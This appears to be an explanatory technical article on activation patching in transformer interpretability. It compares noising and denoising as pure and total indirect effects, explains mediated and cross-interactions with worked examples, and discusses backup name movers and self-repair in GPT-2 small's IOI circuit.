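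A treatment may also lack suitable separable components. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) discusses knee surgery, whose components include the quality of the artificial knee and of the surgeon. If the mediator is the patient's walking speed, each component probably affects it, so separating them would not isolate the effect through walking speed. Path patching doesn't require finding such components in the prompt, because the researcher intervenes on the model's computation. However, the result may describe combinations of activations that no prompt could produce.

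### Scoring a set of paths

Wang and colleagues patch a few paths and look for a large change. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues usually do the reverse. They name the paths that they think produce a behaviour, patch all the others, and hope that the output stays the same. Their average unexplained effect, or AUE, measures how far it moves:

AUE = average of δ(G(x_r), G_H(x_r, x_c))

Here x_r is the reference input and x_c is the counterfactual. G is the model's output, and G_H is the output after patching every path outside the hypothesis H. The function δ measures how different two outputs are. It can be the absolute difference if the outputs are numbers, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence if they are probability distributions. The average is over pairs of inputs.

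The AUE is easier to interpret next to the average total effect, which is the AUE of the hypothesis that no path matters:

proportion explained = 1 − AUE / average total effect

In the two-layer example, suppose a researcher thinks that every path matters except x → f₀ → A → f₁ → Y. For this one pair of inputs, her AUE is 8 and the total effect is 12, so she has explained 33%. The proportion explained can also be negative, as it is when the counterfactual input is −1 instead of 0. The network outputs 6 on that input, so the total effect is 6, but patching the same path still lowers the output by 8, and the proportion explained is −33%. Patching this path alone lowers the output more than patching all four, because the other paths partly offset its effect.

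Because δ has no sign, the AUE is not an average causal effect. If patching raises the output on half the inputs and lowers it by the same amount on the rest, the average path-specific effect is zero but the AUE is large. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prefer an unsigned measure because errors in opposite directions on different inputs should all count against a hypothesis.

They also show how much the result depends on the counterfactual. They gave GPT-2 prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", with N between 0 and 100, and found that the next token was a number with probability 88.1%. This probability did not change when they replaced the outputs of all the heads with outputs from a prompt containing a different number. It fell to 26.9% when they instead added noise to the number's embedding, as in causal tracing. Two heads, 5.6 and 6.1, seem to help the model recognise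 that it has just read a number, since corrupting them with noise made a numerical continuation less likely, while patching them from another number had almost no effect. Patching from another number is therefore useful for studying how the model uses the value of N, because it excludes heads that only detect a number. However, a path that appears unimportant in this test may still be necessary for the model to continue with a number at all.

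### An experiment on induction heads

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their method on induction, the tendency to continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "Nathan" and later the token "N", GPT-2 predicts "athan" next. The simplest explanation involves two attention heads. When token [B] follows token [A], a previous-token head in the first layer stores at [B]'s position the information that the preceding token was [A]. When [A] appears again, an induction head in the next layer uses this information to attend to [B] and copies it.

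The transformer in this experiment had two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. Head 0.0 looked like a previous-token head, and 1.5 and 1.6 looked like induction heads. The dataset was the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 web texts that the model had not seen in training. The counterfactual for each text was another text chosen at random, and δ was the absolute difference in the model's loss on each token. Paths that avoided both induction heads always kept the reference input, so the score is a share of these two heads' effect, not of the whole model's performance. Patching all the paths through the two heads changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average, which counts as 0% explained.

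The first hypothesis followed the simple explanation. The values and queries of the induction heads receive the token at their own position directly, and the keys receive only what head 0.0 writes. This explained 28.2%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then added paths in three steps:

| Hypothesis | What the induction heads may also receive | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| Simple explanation | nothing more | 28.2% |
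| Positional | the same tokens through any first-layer head | 48.6% |
| Longer context | the most recent tokens, in a window of three, for queries and keys | 55.2% |
| Repeated tokens | for head 1.5, the attended token itself in the key | 73.5% |

Several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, so the induction heads could have learnt to read a token through those heads as well as directly. Adding these paths raised the score for the values alone from 64.1% to 86.2%, and for the queries alone from 48.7% to 72.6%. The score for the keys hardly changed, which suggested that the keys also contained information about earlier tokens, and head 0.6 does attend to several recent ones. The model may match two or more tokens before it copies the next one.

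In the last step, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at individual tokens on which the patched model's loss differed from the original's. One text contains "Newport Folk" and later "Newport Jazz". At the second "Newport", the original model predicts "Folk" because of induction. The patched model is worse at induction, so its loss on "Jazz" is lower. The AUE counts this improvement as a failure of the explanation, which is right if the aim is to explain the model's behavior rather than its performance. On some other tokens, the patched model's loss was higher when a word from earlier in the text appeared again, whatever preceded it. They proposed that head 1.5 also does something simpler, which they call parroting: it makes the model more likely to predict words that have already appeared.

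The paper tests the longer-context hypothesis on two subsets of tokens. Its figures imply that the hypothesis explains about 76% of the effect where induction helps and 46% where an uncommon word repeats. For all tokens, the corresponding figure is 44% rather than 55.2%, probably because these figures cover only head 1.5, the subject of that part of the paper, though the paper does not state this.

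The individual scores for the first hypothesis also illustrate how paths overlap. Restricting only the values leaves 35.9% unexplained, only the queries 51.3%, and only the keys 46.7%. These add up to 134%, but all three restrictions together leave 71.8%. We should expect some overlap because an attention head multiplies queries by keys and then uses the result to weight the values. Some of it could also come from taking absolute differences, which can add up to more than the joint change even in a linear model.

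### Sufficient paths may not be all the paths

A score of 73.5% shows that the listed paths, on their own, preserve most of what the induction heads contribute on this dataset. The model may also use other paths for the same purpose, because, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn, the AUE measures whether a set of paths is sufficient, not whether it is complete. They give the example of a behaviour that identical components decide by majority vote. Any set that contains a majority has an AUE of zero, because the remaining votes cannot change the result.

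With five such voters, there are ten sets of three, and each explains 100%. A researcher who finds one of these sets has no reason to prefer it to the other nine. If the researcher instead patched one voter at a time, as in Wang and colleagues' search, all five would appear to have no effect, because no single vote changes the outcome. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues expect a less extreme version of this in real models. If several related signals feed a function that levels off at high values, a few of them may bring it close to its maximum, and adding the rest barely improves the score.

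The same caution applies to their results for GPT-2 small. They added heads in order of individual effect. The hypothesis that only heads 8.8 and 9.1 were important scored 72.8%, and including eight of the 144 heads was enough to reach 98.0%. Some of the other 136 heads could do the same work as those eight without lowering the score.

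## Does a patch measure the pure effect or the total effect?

Noising and denoising the same component can give very different numbers, as they did for name mover 9.9. Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain the difference using Robins and Greenland's definitions. If the clean prompt is the treatment, denoising measures a component's pure indirect effect and noising measures its total indirect effect, so the two differ by the mediated interaction. Which effect is called "pure" depends on which prompt we call the baseline, so the word doesn't establish that denoising isolates the component's own contribution or that noising adds something foreign to it.

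### The four forward passes

Consider one attention head, M. Just after its layer's heads have written their outputs, the residual stream is the sum of what M wrote and M's bypass, which consists of the earlier contents of the stream and the other heads' outputs. Let h and h' be the head's output on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and r and r' the bypass on the same two prompts. Two ordinary runs and two patched runs give all four combinations, which correspond to the four outcomes of the earlier model, Y = 2B + 3M + 4BM:

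| Run | Stream after the heads | Outcome | In the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | r + h | Y(a) | 9 |
| Noising | r + h' | Y(a, M(a')) | 2 |
| Denoising | r' + h | Y(a', M(a)) | 3 |
| Corrupted | r' + h' | Y(a') | 0 |

Denoising raises the outcome from 0 to 3, and noising lowers it from 9 to 2. The difference between the two effects is

[Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))] − [Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')] = 7 − 3 = 4,

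which is VanderWeele's mediated interaction. A positive interaction means that the component does more when the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt, and a negative one means that it does less. The same algebra works for an MLP, whose bypass is the stream that it reads. In models such as Pythia, which apply attention and the MLP in parallel, a head's bypass also includes the MLP in its layer.

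Measuring all three quantities takes little compute. The clean and corrupted runs can be reused for every component, so a researcher needs only two more runs per component. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that makes 290 runs per pair of prompts.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the total indirect effect the natural indirect effect. They write that interaction has been present in every activation patching study, but by their own result this is true only of studies that use noising, which they describe as the current default. Causal tracing and Zhang and Nanda's experiments use denoising, which measures pure effects when the clean prompt is the treatment.

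### Pure relative to which prompt?

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues label the prompts the other way round, with the clean prompt as the baseline and corruption as the treatment. They describe noising a component as measuring its natural indirect effect. The forward passes are the same as before, but each pure effect becomes a total effect with the opposite sign, and vice versa, as in any swap of treatment and baseline:

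| | Clean prompt as treatment | Clean prompt as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | pure indirect effect, 3 | total indirect effect, −3 |
| Noising | total indirect effect, 7 | pure indirect effect, −7 |
| Mediated interaction (total minus pure) | 7 − 3 = 4 | −3 − (−7) = 4 |

Swapping a and a' in the four-term expression above doesn't change the interaction's size or sign. This follows from the formulas, not from an experiment.

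We can see why by rewriting the model. Let b = 1 − B and m = 1 − M, so that b and m are 0 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one. Substituting them into Y = 2B + 3M + 4BM gives

Y = 9 − 6b − 7m + 4bm.

The function is the same, but the coefficient on the mediator alone is now −7 instead of 3. Someone who had seen only this version would call 7 the mediator's own effect and regard 3 as what is left after interaction has reduced it. The coefficient on the product is 4 in both versions.

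Vaidvanathan and colleagues justify the word "pure" by correctly showing that denoising gives the path-specific effect with the bypass blocked. However, blocked paths still carry baseline values. If the clean prompt is the baseline, noising gives the path-specific effect of corruption with the bypass blocked at its clean values. Denoising therefore measures what the component does while the rest of the model is corrupted, and noising measures what it does while the rest is clean. Both measurements depend on the state of the bypass, so neither is free of interaction in an absolute sense.

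Epidemiologists can also relabel, but they usually have a good reason to prefer one baseline. Daniel and colleagues distinguish pure from total effects by whether the exposure is held at 0 or at 1, and for most exposures 0 means no exposure. Ikram and VanderWeele give a medical interpretation that relies on this. High doses of radiation damage the gonads irreversibly, and the damage causes infertility even after the radiation stops. This is a pure indirect effect. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, but in their simplified account the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it leads to cancer only while the reflux continues. The effect of reflux through inflammation is therefore entirely mediated interaction.

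A corrupted prompt, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", is still an ordinary sentence that the model processes. A mirrored prompt, in which "John" is the right answer, could serve as the clean prompt just as well as the original. A researcher who reports a "pure" effect in a transformer therefore has to say which prompt supplied the baseline.

### Components that need a partner or have a substitute

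Heimersheim and Nanda describe their examples of a component that needs two signals, or either of two, as AND and OR gates. Here the two signals come from the mediator and from something in its bypass. Suppose that the logit difference is 4 when the behaviour is intact and 0 when it is lost, and add a case in which the two contributions simply sum:

| Arrangement | Both corrupted | Only mediator clean | Only bypass clean | Both clean | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
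|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| OR | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Additive | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Denoising a single component of an AND arrangement has no effect, and neither does noising a single component of an OR arrangement. In each case, the other kind of patch on the same component produces the total effect. The drug that works only together with the proteins it activates is an example of an AND arrangement.

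Real substitutes are usually imperfect, which makes them easier to detect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that backup components made up for about 70% of a disabled component's contribution. At that rate, noising a component that normally adds 4 to the logit difference would still lower the difference by 1.2.

They also describe an AND arrangement in an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising the head, the neuron or either embedding breaks the behaviour. Denoising the neuron restores it, but denoising the head doesn't, because the neuron still receives a random word in place of "Peace". In general, a denoised component carries the effects of all the clean components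 that fed it, so patching a late component alone can restore a behaviour.

The result changes if the corrupted prompt replaces only "Nobel". The neuron then receives "Peace" in both runs, so denoising the head is enough to restore "Prize". The circuit is the same, but the component that supplies "Peace" no longer differs between the prompts, so its interaction with the head disappears. This fits Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to explore with prompts that differ only slightly, since this makes denoising more sensitive and noising less so.

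Automated searches for circuits mostly use noising, so they have trouble with OR arrangements. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, conclude that a search which tests connections one after another finds only part of an OR gate. As the table shows, corrupting one of two substitutes has no effect, so the search discards that one and leaves it corrupted. The other substitute is now indispensable, so the search keeps it. The order of testing determines which of the two ends up in the circuit.

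Chen and colleagues propose running the search with both noising and denoising and comparing the results. A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find is additive. In their experiments, OR gates typically linked several backup paths for the same function, whereas AND gates often joined paths with different functions that were all necessary. This classification depends on using comparable cut-offs for the two searches, because an additive connection that passes only one cut-off would be mistaken for part of a gate. The classification also hides partial interactions. For example, the mediator in our model has effects of 3 and 7, so both searches could find it and it would count as additive, although interaction accounts for 4 of the 7.

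The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) pairs noising with OR and denoising with AND, the reverse of what Heimersheim and Nanda say. The table supports Heimersheim and Nanda. However, whether a gate is AND or OR depends on which behaviour is being studied. If the clean prompt's answer needs two clean components, then corrupting either one is enough to produce the corrupted prompt's answer, so the same gate is an AND gate for the first answer and an OR gate for the second.

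Suppose one prompt calls for "Mary" and its mirror image calls for "John". Let the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" be 2 when the mediator and the bypass both come from the Mary prompt, and −2 otherwise. With the Mary prompt as the clean one, denoising has an effect of 0 and noising an effect of 4. With the John prompt as the clean one, a researcher would measure "John" minus "Mary" and find an effect of 4 by denoising and 0 by noising. The interaction is 4 in the first analysis and −4 in the second. Its sign changes because the outcome changed sign when the baseline was relabelled. In the previous section, the outcome stayed the same, so relabelling the baseline left the interaction unchanged.

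### Interaction as curvature

Gates are extreme cases, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive a formula for everything in between. Let Ψ be the function the rest of the model applies to the residual stream to produce the outcome. Switching from the corrupted prompt to the clean one changes the component's output by δ_M = h − h' and the bypass by δ_B = r − r'. Adding δ_M, δ_B or both to the corrupted stream gives the streams of the other three runs, so the four streams form the corners of a parallelogram.

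The denoising effect is the change in Ψ along one side of the parallelogram, and the noising effect is the change along the opposite side. The two are equal if the slope of Ψ in the direction δ_M stays the same as we move in the direction δ_B. Second derivatives measure how much such a slope changes, and the matrix that contains all of them is called the Hessian. The result is

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

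where H̄ is the Hessian averaged over the parallelogram. In words, the interaction is the change in the mediator times the average curvature times the change in the bypass.

The proof uses the fundamental theorem of calculus twice. Let g(s, t) be the outcome when a fraction s of δ_M and a fraction t of δ_B have been added to the corrupted stream. Then

interaction = [g(1, 1) − g(0, 1)] − [g(1, 0) − g(0, 0)].

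The first bracket is the noising effect and the second is the denoising effect. Each is the integral of a slope over s, and the difference between the two slopes is the integral of a second derivative over t. Integrating over both s and t gives the average curvature. The formula is exact when Ψ has continuous second derivatives, as it does in a transformer with softmax, layer normalisation and smooth activations such as GELU.

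In our model the stream has two coordinates, B and M. Their mixed second derivative is 4 everywhere and each changes by 1, so the interaction is 1 × 4 × 1 = 4. The component and its bypass can also interact by writing to the same coordinate. If each adds 1 to a single number z, and Ψ(z) = z², the four outcomes are 0, 1, 1 and 4. Denoising has an effect of 1 and noising has an effect of 3, so the interaction is 2, the second derivative of z². A function that levels off has negative curvature, so the second contribution adds less than the first, much as in an OR gate.

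The formula also confirms the result about baselines. Swapping the clean and corrupted prompts reverses the signs of both δ_M and δ_B, so their product and the parallelogram don't change.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive an upper limit from it:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (largest curvature in the parallelogram).

The double bars denote a vector's length. The interaction is zero if either the component or its bypass does not respond to the change of prompt. It is also zero if their effects on Ψ are additive throughout the parallelogram, as they are when Ψ is linear there.

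As a check, they moved the outputs of six heads in the IOI circuit gradually from one prompt's value to the other's. The interaction was roughly proportional to the distance moved, with a negative slope for some heads and a positive slope for others. We would expect this from the formula if the average curvature doesn't change much along the way, since δ_B was the same throughout.

### Why Vig and colleagues found so little interaction

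The size of the edit matters because a smaller edit shrinks the interaction more than the other effects. If the mediator and the bypass both change by a tenth as much, their separate effects fall to about a tenth, but their interaction falls to about a hundredth. In our model, the total effect of the smaller change is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.04 = 0.54. The interaction, 0.04, is 7% of that total, compared with 44% for the full change.

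This is why Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the near-additive effects in Vig and colleagues' study to small edits. The explanation is plausible for the attention heads, where the outcome also changed little.

However, the bound depends on how far the activations move, and the number of edited words doesn't predict that well. Vig and colleagues also changed only one word when they replaced "nurse" with "man", yet the ratio of "he" to "she" rose by a factor of more than 90. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a large edit may still produce a small interaction if the curvature is small in the relevant directions or cancels.

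### How often do the two measures rank heads differently?

Researchers often use patching to rank components and then study the highest-ranked ones. An interaction that raised every score by the same proportion would not change the ranking. Vaidvanathan and colleagues therefore ranked attention heads by their average effect under noising and again under denoising. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, and followed the papers that first described the circuits when matching models to tasks. They ran every patch exactly instead of using the gradient-based approximations that are common in large models.

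| Task | What the corrupted prompt changes | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | one word, from singular to plural | 0.989 |
| IOI | swaps the two names | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | the profession | 0.826 |
| Greater-Than | the last two digits of a year | 0.517 |
| IOI | replaces the names with three unrelated ones | 0.509 |

In the Greater-Than task, the prompt has the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the model should give higher probability to endings above 32. In the corrupted prompt, the first year ends in 01 instead.

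The two IOI rows of the table have the same task, so only the corruption makes their results differ. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the similarity of the prompts. This explanation fits Greater-Than badly, because the corruption there changes only two digits. Another possible explanation follows from the Mary and John example. Noising a component on one pair of prompts compares the same two runs as denoising it on that pair in reverse order. If a dataset contains every pair in both orders, and the outcome is the logit of the clean prompt's answer minus the logit of the other prompt's answer, the average noising effect must equal the average denoising effect. In the Mary and John example, both averages are 2, so the component looks additive even though it interacts strongly on every prompt.

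Swapping two names produces pairs of this kind if each name is equally likely to be the right answer. So does switching a subject between singular and plural, if the dataset contains both singular and plural originals. Replacing the names with unrelated ones doesn't, and neither does always changing a year's ending to 01. The high correlations at the top of the table could therefore come partly from interactions that cancel in the average. Vaidvanathan and colleagues report a result that is consistent with this. When they swapped the names and patched many heads together, the interaction terms averaged close to zero but varied more from prompt to prompt than the pure effects did. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could compare the average absolute size of the interaction across the five datasets.

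A low rank correlation over all heads doesn't by itself show that the two measures disagree about which heads are most important. Most heads have little effect on any one task, so much of their order may be noise. For IOI, Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the measures do disagree, since whole groups of heads from the published circuit rank high on one and low on the other. No other group appears to have published a replication or a reply yet.

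### Compiled programs as a test

One way to evaluate a method for finding circuits is to apply it to a model whose circuit is already known. The compiler Tracr makes such models by translating a short program into transformer weights, so the researcher knows which components carry out the program. Several interpretability benchmarks use these models.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues report that interaction is very small in compiled Tracr models. They attribute this to the models being piecewise affine, meaning that the outcome is a linear function plus a constant within each of several regions. This property rules out interaction only if all four runs fall in the same region. For example, the function max(0, B + M − 1) is piecewise affine, but it equals 0 unless B and M are both 1, so it is an AND gate with an interaction of 1. A compiled program that combines two conditions could well contain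 a step like this.

When interaction is near zero, noising and denoising give a component nearly the same score. A benchmark made of programs with near-zero interaction can show whether a method finds components that act independently, but not whether it would overlook a backup head or a head that works only in combination with another, both of which occur in GPT-2 small. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence about how the method will perform on a trained language model. Benchmark designers could measure the interaction in each program and report results separately for programs where it is large.

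## What happens when mediators depend on one another?

Researchers usually patch heads one at a time to rank them, then combine the highest-ranked into a circuit or disable a whole group to see whether the behaviour persists. The individual effects predict the result of patching several components together only if the components don't interact, and in GPT-2 small they often do.

### An interaction for every subset

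Let E(S) be the fall in the outcome when we noise every component in a set S. E(A) is then the noising effect of one component, or its total indirect effect if the clean prompt is the treatment, as it is throughout this section. For two components, the cross-interaction is what the single effects fail to account for:

x(A, B) = E(A, B) − E(A) − E(B).

With three components there are three pairs and one triple:

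E(A, B, C) = E(A) + E(B) + E(C) + x(A, B) + x(A, C) + x(B, C) + x(A, B, C).

The last term is whatever remains after we have counted the single effects and the pairs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the pattern continues. The effect of patching a set of any size is the sum of the single effects plus one cross-interaction for every subset T of two or more components, where

x(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) E(R),

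summed over all the subsets R of T, with |T| for the number of components in T. The proof adds up these formulas and counts how often each E(R) occurs. If k components of the full set lie outside R, the plus and minus signs on E(R) sum to (1 − 1)ᵏ, which is zero unless R is the full set.

This is an identity that holds for any quantity that depends on a set. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use the same expansion and credit it to a 1964 paper by the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota. We learn something about transformers only by measuring the terms, and their number grows quickly:

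| Components | Pairs | All cross-interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 26 (the IOI circuit) | 325 | 67,108,837 |
| 144 (every head in GPT-2 small) | 10,296 | about 2 × 10⁴³ |

Measuring only the pairs isn't always enough. Suppose any one of three heads can supply an answer worth 4 logits. Noising one or two heads has no effect, so every single-head effect and every pairwise term is zero. The whole effect is in the three-way term, x(A, B, C) = 4.

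Each single effect also includes the component's interaction with its own bypass. For the same arrangement, this mediated interaction has the opposite sign to the cross-interaction between components. In the model Y = 2B + 3M + 4BM, noising M lowers Y by 7, noising B lowers it by 6, and noising both lowers it by 9. The cross-interaction is 9 − 7 − 6 = −4, whereas the mediated interaction was +4. The signs differ because the mediated interaction is the change in a component's effect when the rest of the model becomes clean, while the cross-interaction is the change when another component becomes corrupted. Complementary components therefore have a negative cross-interaction, and substitutes have a positive one.

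### Two rankings of the IOI heads

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers by disabling all three name movers at once. They had found several copies of each type of head and wanted to check whether they had missed any. They used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over prompts that contain three unrelated names. The logit difference barely fell, so they repeated their path patching with the name movers disabled and picked the eight heads with the largest direct effect on the logits. They suspected that the model had learnt to tolerate damage because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

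Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the circuit's heads again on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Their corrupted prompts also use unrelated names, but they patched in the values from each corrupted prompt instead of an average. Seven of the 26 heads illustrate the range of results, with ranks out of all 144 heads:

| Head | Group | Pure indirect effect | Interaction with bypass | Total indirect effect | Rank by pure | Rank by total |
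|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.197 | 0.794 | 0.991 | 8 | 3 |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

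A ranking by total indirect effect puts the heads that write the answer too low. Denoising head 9.9 adds the name "Mary" to a run that lacks it, but when we noise that head, the rest of the model makes up for most of the loss. Noising name mover 9.6 improves the answer. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers fall from ranks 4–12 to ranks 15–128.

A ranking by pure indirect effect misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name. All nine of the circuit's duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads are in the top 26 by total effect, but only head 5.5 is in the top 26 by pure indirect effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that the corrupted prompts contain no repeated name for these heads to process. The choice of outcome probably contributes too. The nine heads help steer the name movers' attention, but when the names in the prompt are Alice, Bob and Charlie,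 steering attention can do little to raise "Mary" above "John".

Both rankings depend on how the prompt is corrupted. If the corrupted prompt swaps the two names instead, none of the four induction heads, including 5.5, ranks in the top 26 by total effect. The effects behind the averages also vary widely between prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect is larger than its mean.

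### Ablating the circuit costs more than ablating every head

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ablated whole sets of heads, replacing their outputs at every token position with those from the paired corrupted prompt. The average falls in the logit difference were:

| | Other 118 heads intact | Other 118 heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| **Circuit intact** | 0 | 1.44 |
| **Circuit ablated** | 4.75 | 3.68 |

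Ablating all 144 heads reduces performance by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from ablating only the circuit's 26 heads. The reduction was also smaller for 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs. Ablating only the other 118 heads reduces performance by 1.44, so the interaction between the two sets is 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, or −2.52 using unrounded figures. This total includes every interaction that involves at least one head from each set.

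The figure of 3.68 is the total effect of changing the prompt. Only attention heads move information between positions, and the last token is the same in both prompts. Replacing every head's output with its output from the corrupted run therefore reproduces that run's logits at the last position.

The circuit ablation goes further by combining corrupted heads with clean ones. The other 118 heads push the model towards the correct name by 1.44 logits when the circuit is intact, but towards the wrong name by 1.08 logits when the circuit is ablated. The claim that these heads "contribute 1.44 logits" is therefore true only of the intact model.

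### Which heads replace the name movers?

The label "backup name mover" suggests that these heads are spare copies that take over when the original name movers fail. We can test this by measuring each backup head's noising effect before and after ablating the three name movers. The change in this effect is the cross-interaction between the backup head and the name movers as a group.

| Head | What it does in the intact model | Noising effect, name movers intact | Change when they are ablated |
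|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | resembles a name mover | 0.113 | −0.015 |
| 10.1 | resembles a name mover | 0.110 | +0.017 |
| 9.0 | resembles a name mover | −0.024 | +0.009 |
| 10.6 | resembles a name mover | 0.177 | +0.097 |
| 10.2 | copies both names | 0.052 | +0.260 |
| 11.9 | copies both names | 0.045 | +0.066 |
| 9.7 | attends to the second "John" | 0.336 | +0.028 |
| 11.2 | copies the first "John" | −0.359 | +0.596 |

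Three of the four heads that resemble name movers hardly change. The largest change is in head 11.2, which normally lowers the logit difference but raises it once the name movers are removed. The eight changes add up to 1.06, and heads 11.2 and 10.2 account for four fifths of that.

The effect of negative name mover 10.7 rises from −1.25 to +0.27. This change of 1.52 is larger than that of all eight backups together. Removing the name movers therefore does little damage partly because a head that opposed them no longer does. McDougall and colleagues found a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. This may explain the change, since such a head has less to suppress when nothing is promoting "Mary".

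Gong and colleagues' results are more favourable to the backups. After they removed the name movers, the direct contribution of the eight backup heads to the logit difference rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68. This is close to the sum of 1.06 from the table, but Gong and colleagues counted only what the heads write directly to the logits, while the noising effects also include the response of later heads. The two results are compatible if the group as a whole compensates but most of the compensation comes from a few heads that are not the ones most like name movers.

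A single pair can also give a misleading idea of the group. Ablating name mover 9.9 alone increases the effect of head 10.10 by 0.050, which makes the two look like weak substitutes. Ablating all three name movers reduces the effect of 10.10 by 0.015, so the terms involving the other two cancel the apparent substitution.

A positive cross-interaction indicates substitution only when both components help. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head have negative cross-interactions, as we would expect if the S-inhibition heads pass on what the others detect. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover have positive cross-interactions, but these heads aren't substitutes. For example, ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 raises the effect of negative name mover 10.7 from −1.25 to −0.62, which means that 10.7 does about half as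 much harm.

MLPs can also replace one another. In the Greater-Than task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating MLP 1 of GPT-2 small reduces performance by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 reduces it by 0.517, but ablating both reduces it by 1.107. This is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects, which suggests that their functions overlap. Hanna and colleagues had described the model's early MLPs largely as a chain, in which most rely on those before them, but a chain should produce negative cross-interactions.

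### Self-repair

In self-repair, later components compensate for the loss of an earlier one. McGrath and colleagues (2023) observed it between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, and called it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied it more systematically. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), Rushing and Nanda attributed some of it to layer normalisation and some to a small number of late MLP neurons that oppose an earlier head but do so less when it is ablated. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single mechanism.

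Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair by comparing two effects of the same head. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) gives their formula as

change in logit difference ≈ −(direct effect) + self-repair.

If a head contributes 2 logits directly but ablating it lowers the logit difference by only 0.5, self-repair is 1.5. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* also reports that self-repair of head 9.9 increases after further training on IOI prompts. It proposes that training creates more backup heads, but leaves testing this to later work.

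Self-repair doesn't require any component to change its behaviour. Suppose a head writes 2 towards the correct answer and a later neuron always subtracts half of what the head writes. Together they contribute 1. If we ablate the head, the neuron has nothing to subtract, so the outcome falls by 1, not 2. The formula counts the difference of 1 as self-repair, even though the neuron followed the same rule throughout. This model is linear, so it has no interaction. Self-repair is an effect along paths through later components, and some or none of it may be interaction.

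Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general works like this. An ordinary ablation can't distinguish a component that switches on after a loss from one that responds in proportion, because it tests only one size of change. They therefore tested a range of sizes. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53–57% of the effect of switching between the paired statements. They moved these neurons in steps from their values on one statement to their values on the other, and at each step measured how much later components contributed to the answer.

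If a component switches on, its response should stay flat and then rise, whereas a proportional response should follow a straight line. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the original neurons. Lines fitted to three step sizes also predicted the responses at intermediate steps, explaining 65–91% of the variation depending on the model. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten testable heads fitted a line, and all seven were of the opposing kind.

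These results are limited evidence for a constant opposition that ablation releases. Ahmad and colleagues studied one main task, with components they had chosen because their weights promote or suppress words about truth. The response is also linear only for values between those of the two statements. It levels off outside that range, and zero ablation often sets values there.

Layers can also oppose one another in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in ordinary text. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to partly oppose the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 means unrelated directions and −1 exact opposites). Strengthening or weakening one layer's contribution changed the next layer's correction roughly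 in proportion. The pattern did not appear in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup name movers there.

### Letting later components respond, or freezing them

The two effects in Rushing and Nanda's formula come from two experiments in which we ablate a head. In one, every later component recomputes, and in the other, we freeze the later components at their clean values. Wang and colleagues' path patching to the logits is an experiment of the second kind because it freezes the other heads, although it lets the MLPs recompute. This is why the name movers stood out in their search, even though two of the three have noising effects below 0.4 and the third has a negative one.

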